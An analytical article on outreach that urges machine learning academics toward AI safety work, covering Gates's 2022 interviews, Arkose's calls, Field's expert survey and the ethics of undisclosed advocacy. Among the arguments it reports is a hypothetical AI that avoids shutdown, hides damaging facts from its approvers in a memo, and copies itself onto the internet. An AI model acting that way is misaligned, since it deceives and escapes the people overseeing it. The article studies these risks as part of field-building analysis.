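# Direct outreach to machine learning professors and lab researchers about AI risk: one-to-one calls and invitation-only workshops

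## Who is contacted, by whom and why

In AI safety, direct outreach means contacting chosen researchers individually, usually by email, without waiting for them to apply. The recipients are professors, advanced PhD students, and company scientists and engineers who already publish or work in machine learning. Many of them have given little thought to the dangers of advanced AI, and the senders hope that some will turn part of their research toward those dangers. Since 2022, a few nonprofit organizations have tried this through one-to-one calls, invitation-only workshops and offers of computing power.

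AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. The people who do this outreach mainly mean harm from advanced systems, including human extinction. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists it as one of four problems, alongside making systems withstand hazards, identifying hazards, and reducing the hazards of deployment. Field-building means increasing the number or quality of people in a research field, rather than doing the research. Direct outreach is one kind of field-building; courses and fellowships for students are others.

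Academics understand "AI safety" in different ways. Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes conversations he had as a student in Tübingen with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them PhD students. Some took the term to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. He grants that a very wide definition includes these. Under that definition, a professor who works on reliable medical software can truthfully claim to work on safety, so any count of professors "in AI safety" depends heavily on the definition used.

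### How machine learning research works

A university group consists of a professor and the students and postdocs they supervise. The professor raises the money and sets the broad topics. The students run most of the experiments, usually on whatever the grants pay for. If the professor changes direction, several junior researchers may follow, and so may students who join later.

Companies employ their own researchers and now build nearly all the AI systems most relevant to this outreach. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts industry's share of notable AI models at over 90%. A campaign that contacted only professors would therefore miss most of the people working on the leading models.

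Both groups publish mainly at conferences. The three main ones are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In 2025, NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290. About 26,000 people registered, roughly twenty times the attendance in 2010. In 2026, ICML received 24,661 submissions to its main track and accepted 6,552.

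Researchers judge each other's papers. In 2025, NeurIPS needed almost 22,000 technical reviewers and about 2,000 area chairs to oversee them. ICML requires every author with four or more submissions to agree to review.

Outreach organizers can use the conferences' lists of accepted papers as a public directory of active researchers, sorted by topic. The conferences also bring thousands of those researchers to one city in the same week, so an organizer can hold a small meeting the day before without guests having to make a separate trip. This is harder than usual this year because NeurIPS (2026) opens in Sydney on December 6 and has satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris.

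### Three organizations, three kinds of contact

Arkose was a small nonprofit that offered one-to-one calls to mid-career machine learning professionals until it closed in 2025 for lack of funding. Its founder, Vael Gates, had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of AI. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that does safety research and runs events, including the Alignment Workshops, which began in San Francisco in February 2023, according to FAR.AI's *Past Events*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), directed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, is best known for a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. CAIS also runs courses and prize competitions, and gives safety researchers free use of a computing cluster.

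These three efforts are connected, so they are not independent experiments. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* explains that Gates handed over the running of Arkose and then moved to FAR.AI. FAR.AI and CAIS held a joint workshop in May 2026.

In *Offering AI safety support calls for ML professionals*, Arkose offered private calls of 30 to 45 minutes, with advice tailored to the researcher's situation: safety papers in their own area, grants and jobs to apply for, and introductions to possible collaborators. The researcher can also ask naive questions, or say that AI risk sounds like science fiction, without colleagues listening.

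Organizers choose who attends a closed meeting, even when people can apply. *My First AI Safety Workshop*, one attendee's account of FAR.AI's London workshop in March 2026, describes a form with questions about previous experience, goals for the event, and whom the applicant hoped to meet. At such a meeting, a skeptical professor can see a room of respected peers who take the subject seriously, which isn't possible on a phone call.

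Offering a lab resources works differently because it doesn't require anyone to change their opinion. Academics are short of computing power. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, far beyond the reach of any university. A researcher who finds talk of extinction silly may still apply for free computing time and do good safety work with it, or may use it for roughly what they had already planned.

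### The case for established researchers

Most field-building aims at students, who are easier to reach and have not yet committed themselves. The first argument for contacting senior researchers is their skill. In its 2025 funding appeal, Arkose argued that AI safety was short of people who combine strong machine learning credentials with a deep understanding of the risk. Students need years to acquire the credentials, while professors already have them and lack only the understanding, which in principle takes much less time to gain. Arkose's goal was modest. It called bringing a senior person's involvement forward by one to three months "a great outcome".

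A professor also brings other people into the field, most clearly by supervising students. Supervision may have become more valuable as student interest has grown, since plentiful students would make qualified supervisors the scarcer resource. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

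Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argued in 2024, however, that demand for advisors was pushing some language researchers into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Some professors will therefore move into the field because their students want to work on it, whether or not anyone emails them.

Hobbhahn thinks these conversations matter even when they lead to no new research, because academics review papers, advise on funding and teach the next generation. The reviewing part of the argument looks weak for outreach on the scale that anyone has tried. Three hundred conversations would reach a number of people equal to less than 2% of the reviewers NeurIPS used in 2025, so a given safety paper would be unlikely to go to one of them. Area chairs are a better target because there are about a tenth as many of them and they have more say over each decision.

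A professor's standing is harder to measure and may matter more. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel toward a religious recruiter. A well-known professor who takes the subject seriously makes it safer for others to do so. Hobbhahn found that his conversations got easier over the years, which he attributes partly to being able to point to respected academics in the field. He also credits better arguments, more impressive AI systems and his own growing seniority, so his experience can't show how much each factor contributed.

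### What the case assumes

This outreach depends on three assumptions, none of them obvious: that established researchers can be persuaded, that those who are persuaded will do useful work, and that the approach will not put off the rest.

Most of the academics Hobbhahn met were more open than he had expected, and many asked how they could contribute, but they rarely changed what they did. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, perhaps because their status rests on their current field, or because they have watched earlier waves of AI enthusiasm collapse. He spoke to only a handful of professors and warns against relying on this finding. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, which reanalyzed a larger dataset from the research group AI Impacts, offers some support. It found more sympathy for alignment research among researchers with five years' experience or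 less. An organization that targets professors is therefore probably working with the harder audience, and needs each success to have more impact.

Hobbhahn met many people who preferred to redescribe their existing topic as safety rather than change it, and he admits to having done so himself. Researchers have an incentive to do this because they must keep publishing, which is harder in a new subject where they have no record, and they benefit from a fashionable label. He therefore suggested topics close to the person's current work, such as reward design for someone in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or interpretability for someone who studies neural networks. Choosing a nearby topic makes it easier to switch, but also easier to pass off existing work as safety research.

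People who do this work worry most about putting researchers off. Hobbhahn found that listeners took him less seriously when he opened with human extinction, and he stopped raising it unless asked. Hendrycks and his co-authors made a similar choice in their 2021 paper. Hendrycks later explained that they wrote it for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. A reader asked Arkose why funders had turned it down. Arkose said they might fear that a clumsy approach would leave senior people less interested than before, but stressed that this was only a guess.

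The last two assumptions conflict. A pitch about robustness or interpretability offends nobody, but it gives listeners little reason to choose the problems that matter for catastrophic risk over the ones they already work on. Talking about catastrophe gives them that reason but puts some of them off.

### A survey of 111 AI experts

Much outreach also rests on the hope that researchers are unconcerned because they are uninformed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers the most direct evidence on this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those he emailed were NeurIPS authors, but he also wrote to about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he was working. Two thirds of the respondents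 were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Field asked how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature:

| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
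| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, and at least 37% knew a little about it.

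The link between familiarity with AI safety concepts and concern about AI risk varied by question. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, but the correlation was modest (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The link was a little stronger for the belief that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed with that statement, compared with 41% of the others.

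But Field also asked whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is close to what outreach tries to persuade them of. He found no significant relationship between familiarity and agreement. About 77% agreed, and 43% called the risks overstated, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have held both views.

Even where the correlation exists, it does not show that informing people makes them concerned. People also read about things that already worry them, which would produce the same correlation. A taste for abstract argument could lead someone both to read the safety literature and to worry about AI. People who already cared about the subject may also have been more likely to answer the email, as Field acknowledges.

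The mix of respondents may also explain much of the 0.23. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 on the "overstated" question, about 1.3 standard deviations below the sample's mean of 3.13. If they were equally far above the mean in familiarity, this 9% of respondents would account for about 0.15 of the 0.23, leaving only about 0.08 for everyone else, including the professors and engineers whom outreach is meant to reach.

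Field ran one randomized experiment, in which each respondent read one of four short passages. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift was not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage, or just over 20 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading a passage alone for under five minutes is also a much weaker intervention than talking for half an hour with someone who knows the researcher's field, so the null result is poor evidence that calls don't work.

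## One-to-one interviews with 97 researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates paid them for their time, presented two arguments about the dangers of advanced AI, and argued back when they disagreed. Gates published 83 of the transcripts with the interviewees' permission, nearly all of them anonymized. Arkose grew out of this project.

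### Selection and the cold email

According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of the 97 researchers at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Elsewhere Gates refers to accepted papers, which would make this a more select group. Gates found the other five through recommendations. They were mostly senior people at particular organizations whose opinions about safety Gates especially wanted to hear.

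Gates emailed randomly selected researchers but recalled a response rate usually below 5%, which implies at least 1,800 emails for 92 interviews. Those who agreed tended to be friendly, sociable people who had the time and wanted to help, talk about their work or earn the money.

The researchers were also young, with a median age of 30, estimated from graduation dates. Of the 97, 38 were PhD students and only 15 were professors, ten of them assistant professors. The interviews are therefore better evidence about advanced students than about professors, and much of the case for this outreach depends on professors.

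Gates modelled the cold email on an ordinary academic request to take part in a paid survey. It introduced Gates as a Stanford postdoc studying how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of the field. It gave two sample questions: what are the largest benefits and risks of AI, and what would you like your colleagues to believe about AI? It did not mention AI safety. In a talk at Stanford in June 2022, Gates said the email left out the risks of advanced AI "to avoid biasing the sample".

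Eighty-six of the interviews were part of an academic study that a university ethics board oversaw. The other 11, with the five recommended researchers and six conference authors, were a separate effort. Gates paid more for these and got permission in advance to publish the transcripts.

### The conversation

Gates began with easy questions about what the researchers worked on and how they came to it. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), recorded on the first day with a machine learning researcher who agreed to be named, Gates calls this opening the "softball section". Gates then asked what they found most exciting and most worrying about AI, and what the world might look like in 50 years or more, which was further ahead than most of them had ever thought.

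Then Gates asked when, if ever, AI would become general enough to do any human job, including a chief executive's. Gates usually introduced the question by briefly describing how far the field had come since 2012 and how much money and talent was now going into it. The question had to come early because the two arguments that followed make little sense to someone who thinks such systems are impossible.

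One argument, about alignment, was that highly intelligent systems will not pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to turn these instructions into a mathematical objective that a machine can optimize, and perhaps nobody will by the time such a machine exists.

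The other argument, about shutdown, is an instance of the instrumental convergence that Field asked about. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once off. If the AI executive needs human approval for its plans, it might write a one-page memo that leaves out whatever would make people refuse.

Gates debated the researchers' answers with them. Some said people could simply turn the machine off, and Gates replied that a system that reasons as well as a person would foresee this and might copy itself onto the internet first. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Gates answered that most humans have much less power than such a system would, and are far more like one another than like it. Gates was more sympathetic to researchers who said that nobody can predict the failures of future systems until those systems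 are closer, and agreed that waiting makes sense if they are centuries away. When people wanted to discuss consciousness, Gates steered the conversation back to risk, because an AI doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous.

If time allowed, Gates finished by asking whether the person would work on alignment and whether the interview had changed their mind about anything. Afterwards, Gates emailed them a list of things to read. Gates compiled the list haphazardly, adding to it as conversations revealed new needs, and it eventually included the names of academics who were publishing on alignment and recruiting students. Gates rarely mentioned LessWrong, the web forum where much early writing on alignment appeared, unless the subject had come up and the researcher had reacted well. Gates wanted the field to have room for people who would never enjoy that forum.

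### What the interviewees said, then and later

Among the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety in some sense and 41% had heard of AI alignment. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT's release, so these figures are now out of date. At most a third of Field's respondents had never heard of the alignment problem, compared with 59% of the 2022 interviewees, although Field's sample included some safety researchers. An outreach worker today will spend less of an hour-long call defining terms.

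The other results need more care because the number of people who answered varied by question. The last column of this table shows what each share would be if everyone who did not answer had said no.

| Answer | Count | Share of those who answered | Share of all 97 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Called the alignment argument valid at some point | 55 of 95 | 58% | 57% |
| Called the shutdown argument valid at some point | 55 of 91 | 60% | 57% |
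| Had changed their mind about something during the interview | 24 of 58 | 41% | 25% |
| Might be interested in alignment research | 13 of 55 | 24% | 13% |
| Five to six months later, reported a lasting effect on their beliefs | 42 of 82 | 51% | 43% |
| Five to six months later, reported a new action at work | 12 of 82 | 15% | 12% |

The gap is widest for the questions about changing one's mind and doing alignment research. Gates tended to skip the research question with people who thought general AI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, and avoided asking obviously unmoved people whether they had changed their minds. Gates also asked both questions more often in later interviews, so some people missed them because they were interviewed early. The true share with some interest in alignment research is probably between 13% and 24%.

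The counts for the two arguments are also generous because they include anyone who called an argument valid at any point. At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation. One assistant, who had not done the interviews, labelled most of the answers knowing who had given them, and Gates did not check all the labels. Gates reported in June 2022 that researchers had seemed to resist the shutdown argument much more than the alignment argument, but the final counts were level.

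Those who rejected the arguments often expected engineers to deal with the problem as part of their ordinary work, by testing systems before release, choosing better objectives or keeping humans in charge. Seventeen people thought misuse of AI was the bigger problem. Eleven thought other large-scale risks were worse, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine midway through the interviews may have influenced some of their answers.

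Almost all of the 13 who might be interested said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. People who said no mostly had other priorities, wanted to see the danger in existing systems first, or thought they were too far from the forefront to help.

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed the 86 people in the academic study to ask whether Gates could publish their transcript, whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. 95% replied, which is unusually high for an email to busy strangers and suggests that few of them resented the interview.

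The most encouraging number in the project is the 51% who reported a lasting effect, but the question did not specify the direction of the effect. A researcher who came away more certain that the worry is unfounded could truthfully answer yes. This may have happened, since 45% of those who had called the alignment argument valid reported a lasting effect, a lower share than among those who had not. The project's explanation is that even unconvinced people found the discussion interesting. That may be right, but if so, the 51% mostly measures how memorable the interview was.

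The 12 new actions look more solid, though an "action" could be anything from reading a paper to starting a project. None of the 12 people who reported one had expressed interest in alignment research when Gates interviewed them; they had either said no or not answered the question. Eleven of the 13 interested people replied to the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new. With numbers this small, that would happen by chance about 15% of the time, so it doesn't prove that interest is unrelated to later action, but stated interest at the end of a call is a poor substitute for finding out later what the person did.

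Gates also looked for traits that would identify promising researchers in advance, and found few. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of about 0.37 among 67 people), and those in reinforcement learning were more receptive than those in computer vision. Age made little difference, which doesn't fit Hobbhahn's impression of professors, but 15 professors are too few to settle the question. Saying at the end of the interview that it had changed one's mind was the only answer at all strongly associated with a lasting effect. The project tested dozens of such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the weaker ones are probably due to chance.

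### An attempt to scale up

In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (July 2022), Gates set out to learn whether other people could do this work. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid for the Hub, which would train people below postdoc level to hold similar conversations. Gates called this the "highest-risk" project on the list and admitted that it might soon look like a bad idea. Bad outreach could do more harm with researchers than with students. Gates also warned enthusiasts not to start on their own, because status among senior researchers is more complicated than outsiders can see.

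FTX collapsed in November 2022, Gates stopped hiring, and the Hub closed in February 2023. *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2023) mentions a couple of good candidates for interviewer but nothing "firmly set in motion". So the 2022 results come from one interviewer. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates credits a friendly manner, a decent knowledge of the arguments and a Stanford position. Gates held the 97 interviews in 31 days, found them tiring, and wanted a method that didn't take an hour of a skilled person's time per researcher.

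The Hub responded with a reading survey, which Gates ran with Collin Burns. They paired introductory articles and talks on AI safety with questions meant to make researchers engage critically. The pilot took about five hours, including three and a half for the readings, and 28 authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR completed it. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022) reports that participants preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers, liked Jacob Steinhardt's best, and liked Joe Carlsmith's philosophical talk on existential risk least.

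Afterwards, 8 of the 28 seemed interested in alignment, two of them highly, and two seemed "actively aggravated". Gates wrote that "This ratio is not great" and wanted better numbers before expanding. The 29% who seemed interested is slightly more than the 24% from the interviews, but the survey took at least five times as much of each researcher's time, and people willing to spend five hours on a subject are presumably more curious about it than most. Annoying one researcher for every one who seems highly interested is also a poor result if the annoyed researchers talk to their colleagues. There is no matching count of researchers annoyed by the interviews, so we can't tell whether conversation does less damage, although an interviewer can notice irritation and change the subject.

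A reader of the survey results objected that the project seemed to assume the arguments were correct and only their framing was in question. The reader suggested that knowledgeable researchers might have good reasons for their different priorities, and that someone should find out what those were. Gates replied that the interviews did ask for reasons, and that disagreement was unsurprising because a selfish person might rationally work on AI even if the risk were high. This explains why someone might keep working on AI despite the danger, but it doesn't address the reader's suggestion that the researchers might be right about the danger.

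By early 2023 Gates planned to rename the organization Arkose, narrow its scope and combine surveys with interviews. The ultimate measure of this outreach would be how many people took up alignment research because of it, but nobody has estimated that number for the 97 interviews.

### Hobbhahn's unpaid conversations

Hobbhahn reached a similar number of academics with no grant and no sampling plan. His 100 to 200 conversations ranged from short chats to invited talks, so they are not equivalent to that many interviews. He spoke to his own lab and to a European network of machine learning researchers. He and a colleague also made a poster in about an hour, titled "AI safety introduction – questions welcome", and stood beside it at two gatherings of roughly 150 and 200 PhD students.

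Hobbhahn at first tried to convince people to consider working on safety. Most of these conversations felt like failures because hardly anyone changes their life after one talk, and he became less willing to take criticism seriously. He switched to explaining why some people think the problem matters, and then suggesting a few research topics the listener could work on. He thinks listeners prefer this because it leaves them free to draw their own conclusions. It also relieves the speaker of some of the pressure to win the argument.

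His usual opening was technical. He asked people to consider how good GPT-3 already was, how good a similar system might be in ten years, and what could go wrong if nobody understood or could control it. Afterwards he sent papers, since PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously. When someone presented their existing work as safety research, he asked questions such as what problem it addressed and why that problem was relevant to safety. When a reader asked whether he had persuaded anyone that AI might cause human extinction, he replied that he probably hadn't in a first conversation, though several people found the idea more plausible over time.

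Most of the academics he met worried more about people misusing AI than about AI going wrong by itself. He knows of some who entered the field because of these conversations but doesn't say how many. He later estimated that probably fewer than one in ten of the people he spoke to meaningfully changed what they did. By then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so the estimate is at best a rough guide to how academics responded. It is lower than the 15% who reported new actions to Gates, as one would expect, because he counted only changes he judged meaningful and the 15% includes any new action.

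### Should the invitation have said more?

The people Gates emailed agreed to an hour-long interview about their views on AI, but the email didn't mention that the interviewer also hoped to change those views. Gates was open about this aim with fellow outreach workers, comparing the interviewer's role to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and recommending the transcripts to anyone planning outreach. This raises the question of whether interviewers who also hope to persuade should say so when they recruit participants.

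The case for leaving AI safety out of the email begins with the value of the research. Stanford HAI, announcing Gates's talk, said that society lacks an understanding of how AI researchers see the benefits and risks of their work. An email about AI safety would have drawn people who already cared about it or wanted to argue against it, making the finding that 41% had heard of alignment worthless. Social scientists often withhold the exact subject of a study for this reason, and an ethics board oversaw the main study here. The harm to participants was also slight. They were adults, paid for their time, and free to reject the arguments they heard about their own field. When Gates wrote again months later, 72 of the 82 who replied agreed to let their transcripts be published, and people who felt tricked would have had little reason to agree.

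On the other side, people can't consent to something they don't know about. Some researchers would describe their opinions to a postdoc but refuse an hour with an advocate, and an invitation that hides the advocacy denies them that choice. If mentioning it would have lowered the response rate, that is evidence that it mattered to them. The research defense is also weaker than it looks, because arguing with people affects the opinions they report. The answers to the awareness questions are still usable, but a researcher who calls an argument valid after ten minutes of rebuttals may believe it or may just be being polite to a friendly interviewer who is paying them. The approach also puts the field's reputation at risk, because academics who already compare safety advocates to religious recruiters would probably trust them even less if they learned that a survey had doubled as outreach.

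The reason for silence arguably applies only to measuring researchers' views. Gates could have invited people to discuss "arguments about the future of AI, some of which the interviewer finds convincing", asked what they had heard of before presenting anything, and explained the outreach purpose at the end. That would have protected most of the useful data while warning people to expect a debate. Gates never tested one email against another, so we don't know how many interviews this would have lost. When the purpose is only to interest people in safety, there is no sample to protect, so vagueness isn't justified. Arkose later offered its calls openly as AI safety support.

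## Arkose's calls: from cold email to follow-up

Arkose kept the conversational format of Gates's 2022 interviews but did not run its calls as a study. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals to introduce them to AI safety and help them start working on it. The calls averaged 37 minutes and ranged from 10 to 79. Only 4% of these people had a second or third call, so Arkose usually had about half an hour, plus some emails afterwards, to influence what a researcher did.

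To see how the process worked, imagine a professor who studies why image classifiers fail on misleading inputs and had a paper on this at ICML 2023. The professor has seen AI risk in the news but never looked into it.

### Finding people and writing to them

Arkose kept a database of authors whose work NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR had accepted. In a later funding request, Arkose said that in late 2023 its staff ranked these authors by how likely they seemed to take an interest. They worked down the list, inviting 200 to 500 people a week to book a call.

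The invitation was close to a form letter. Arkose told a reader of the 2025 funding appeal that staff adjusted it only coarsely, for instance by whether the recipient worked at a university or a company. Staff did the tailoring on the call, so they spent time on it only for the few who replied.

Overall, 2.3% of recipients responded. This is about what one would expect, since Gates had usually got less than 5% in 2022 while offering payment. According to Arkose, the rate fell from 2.9% under Gates to 1.7% after Victoria Brook took over as director in mid-2024. Staff had already written to the most promising people on the list. Brook also worked on British time, so researchers in the United States had to take their calls in the morning.

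The shrinking list is the more serious of these two causes because better office hours can't fix it. At 500 invitations a week, Arkose would write to 26,000 people a year, about as many as registered for NeurIPS in 2025. Arkose acknowledged that it might run out of people to contact. It tried writing to cybersecurity professionals and considered contacting astrophysicists, who often have experience with machine learning and very large datasets.

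The published email figures are hard to reconcile. Arkose held calls over about 80 weeks. If it emailed 200 to 500 people in each of those weeks, it would have sent 16,000 to 40,000 invitations, and a 2.3% response rate would have produced roughly 370 to 920 replies. But only 179 of its calls came from direct email. Some people may have replied to decline, or agreed to a call and not attended. Arkose may also have sent far fewer emails in some weeks, for example while it was changing directors.

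If every response was a booked call, 179 calls would have taken only about 7,800 invitations, or fewer than 100 a week. One call therefore took between 43 and 220 invitations. For anyone planning a similar program, the 2.3% response rate may overstate the share of people who will talk to them.

Email also supplied a smaller share of calls over time. According to Arkose, it accounted for 66% of the first 223 calls, or about 147. The final total from email was 179, which leaves only about 32 of the next 88 people, or a little over a third. (Arkose may have counted slightly different kinds of email in the two figures, but probably not enough to change this pattern.) The rest were referred or applied on the website. By its last months, Arkose was mostly talking to people who had approached it or been referred, although it had concluded that much of its counterfactual effect, the difference it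 made to what people would otherwise have done, came from direct outreach.

### On the call

When someone had come through email, the caller first explained why anyone might worry about large-scale risks from AI, then discussed technical safety research close to the person's own field and ways to get involved. People who came from elsewhere, such as the MATS program or the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, generally knew more about the subject, so Arkose spent their calls on what safety organizations needed and on specific next steps. If people already had plans, the caller gave feedback on them.

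Arkose took a different approach with professors, who have secure jobs and rarely want career coaching. It found it useful to stress the good they could do and "the simple legitimacy of the work", meaning that AI safety is a serious field in which researchers can publish at the top conferences and win grants. The caller then discussed where the professor's research overlapped with safety and mentioned any open funding that suited it.

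The caller could draw on two public lists for this. Arkose's *AI Safety Papers* sorts reading by research area and briefly explains why each area matters for advanced AI. The relevant section for the imaginary professor is robustness, which includes work on attacks that make language models ignore their safety training. Its explanation is that as models become more capable, they get harder to monitor, people have more reason to break their safeguards, and the models may become deceptive. Someone who has spent years fooling image classifiers could apply much the same skills to language models. Other sections would suit people who work on interpretability, model evaluation, or supervising systems that can do things their supervisors can't.

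The other list, Arkose's *Opportunities* (2025), includes grants from the UK AI Security Institute, the US National Science Foundation and private funders, as well as computing resources for interpretability research. It also includes year-long residencies in Berkeley paying $100,000 to $300,000 and the form for expressing interest in FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop, so a call could lead to a workshop.

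How much of this was useful depended on when a professor read it. The version of May 27, 2025 still listed a request for technical safety proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) with a deadline of April 15.

This pitch is quite different from Gates's in 2022, when the interviews were often longer and two arguments about danger took up much of the time. Arkose still introduced catastrophic risk, but had 37 minutes to cover that, the research, the funding and any plans the person already had. The change makes sense for professors, who have to publish and pay their students regardless of what they believe about extinction. But it also makes it easier to relabel existing work as safety, as Hobbhahn saw academics do. The caller could only guess at a professor's motives, and would rarely speak to them again.

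The caller did not need to be a machine learning researcher. Brook had a background in medicine and neuroscience, and had then worked at several small AI safety organizations. Arkose's job advertisement from early 2024, *AI Safety Call Specialist (9-month fixed term)*, was for people who could argue for their positions, skim research abstracts and, ideally, define an idea like scalable oversight in a sentence. Applicants would play the caller in a mock call, with Gates as an AI professional. The job paid $75,000 to $95,000 a year.

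A generalist can explain a field and its funding but would struggle in a technical argument with a professor about the professor's specialty. Arkose worried about giving experienced people the impression that AI safety was junior or inexpert, and cited this as a reason not to grow quickly. It handled technical questions by introducing people to specialists.

### After the call

By the end, Arkose had 41 advisors, all experts in AI safety, and introduced people to advisors whose research interests clearly matched theirs. The imaginary professor might have discussed a possible project with an advisor who already worked on attacks against language models.

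The feedback on these introductions is positive but comes from few people. Of 14 people who answered Arkose's questions six weeks after an introduction, nine had spoken to the advisor, and all nine called the connection valuable or extremely valuable. Nine advisors who had spoken to a researcher also gave feedback, and seven were positive. The advisors' opinions are more informative than their number suggests, because an expert can judge better than the researcher whether the researcher has something to contribute.

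Arkose also asked people to set goals and later checked on their progress. Of the 311 people, 114 (37%) set goals. This took more commitment than ticking a box on a feedback form, but the figure includes people whether or not they met their goals. Arkose offered six months of further help by email to those who wanted it.

Arkose's approach depended on one good conversation being enough for most people. Limiting each person to one call let Arkose reach more researchers, and busy professors might not have agreed to a series. But Arkose listed the task being "just too hard to do" among the main ways it could fail. Changing direction in mid-career is difficult even for people who are interested, and harder for those who have only just heard of the problem.

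### Who Arkose reached

After each call that came from email, Arkose judged how much the person had already known about AI safety. Arkose reported in the 2025 appeal that 46% had known nothing about it. Another 25% were "sympathetic", meaning they had heard vague arguments but were largely unfamiliar with the subject.

The 46% is surprisingly high, given that 76% of Gates's interviewees had already heard of AI safety in some sense in 2022, before ChatGPT. Arkose probably meant knowledge of the arguments, a stricter test than having heard the phrase. It also chose people who seemed likely to benefit from a call, which should have favored newcomers.

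These percentages imply that about 82 of the 179 people in the email calls had no prior knowledge and 45 had a little. That makes 127 newcomers, about two in five of everyone Arkose spoke to. There were probably a few more among the other 132 people, but as a group they knew more about the subject. Arkose described itself as focusing on people new to AI safety, but most of its calls were probably with people who already knew something about it.

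Arkose did not track location carefully, but found locations for 56% of its calls, mainly those that came from email outreach. Of these, 90% were with people in the United States, Britain or the rest of Europe. Only 17 were with people elsewhere, including China, South Korea and Singapore. Arkose warned that the numbers might contain some errors.

Arkose spoke to people at places like Google, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, according to its home page, which also carried testimonials. Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science, said he had already realized that his research vision was close to that of the alignment community, and then needed to understand its culture and find funding. Gates gave him a map of the field "over a few calls and emails", and he called the effect on his work "immense". Christian Schroeder de Witt, then a postdoc at Oxford, was already doing safety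 research, and valued the people Gates put him in touch with during a visit to Berkeley. Hannes Whittingham, a machine learning scientist, was already planning a career change.

Organizations choose their testimonials, so these are likely to be among the best results, but nobody quoted on the page describes going from unconcerned about AI to concerned because of a call. They mostly praise Arkose for helping them find their way around a field they had already decided to enter or were considering. That help may well have been valuable, particularly to a professor who could redirect a whole research group, but it is different from persuading a stranger. People who first heard the arguments on a call might also take longer to have something to write a testimonial about.

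### What people reported

Arkose sent a feedback form immediately after a first call. The main outcome was self-reported acceleration, a person's estimate of how much sooner the call would make them engage with AI safety. The most detailed figures come from August 2024, when Arkose had held 161 calls and received 86 responses. The counts below are calculated from the percentages it published.

| Expected effect of the call | People | Share of the 86 who answered | Share of all 161 calls |
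| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 3 months sooner | 53 | 61.6% | 33% |
| 3 to 12 months sooner | 12 | 13.9% | 7% |
| Significant change of path | 3 | 3.5% | 2% |
| No acceleration reported | 18 | 21% | 11% |
| No answer | 75 | – | 47% |

The top three rows add up to the 79% that Arkose usually quoted, but most of these people expected a small effect. An answer of "up to three months" could mean a gain of only a week. In a later set of 115 answers, 42 people chose one to three months. If the other proportions stayed about the same, roughly another 29 expected to gain less than a month.

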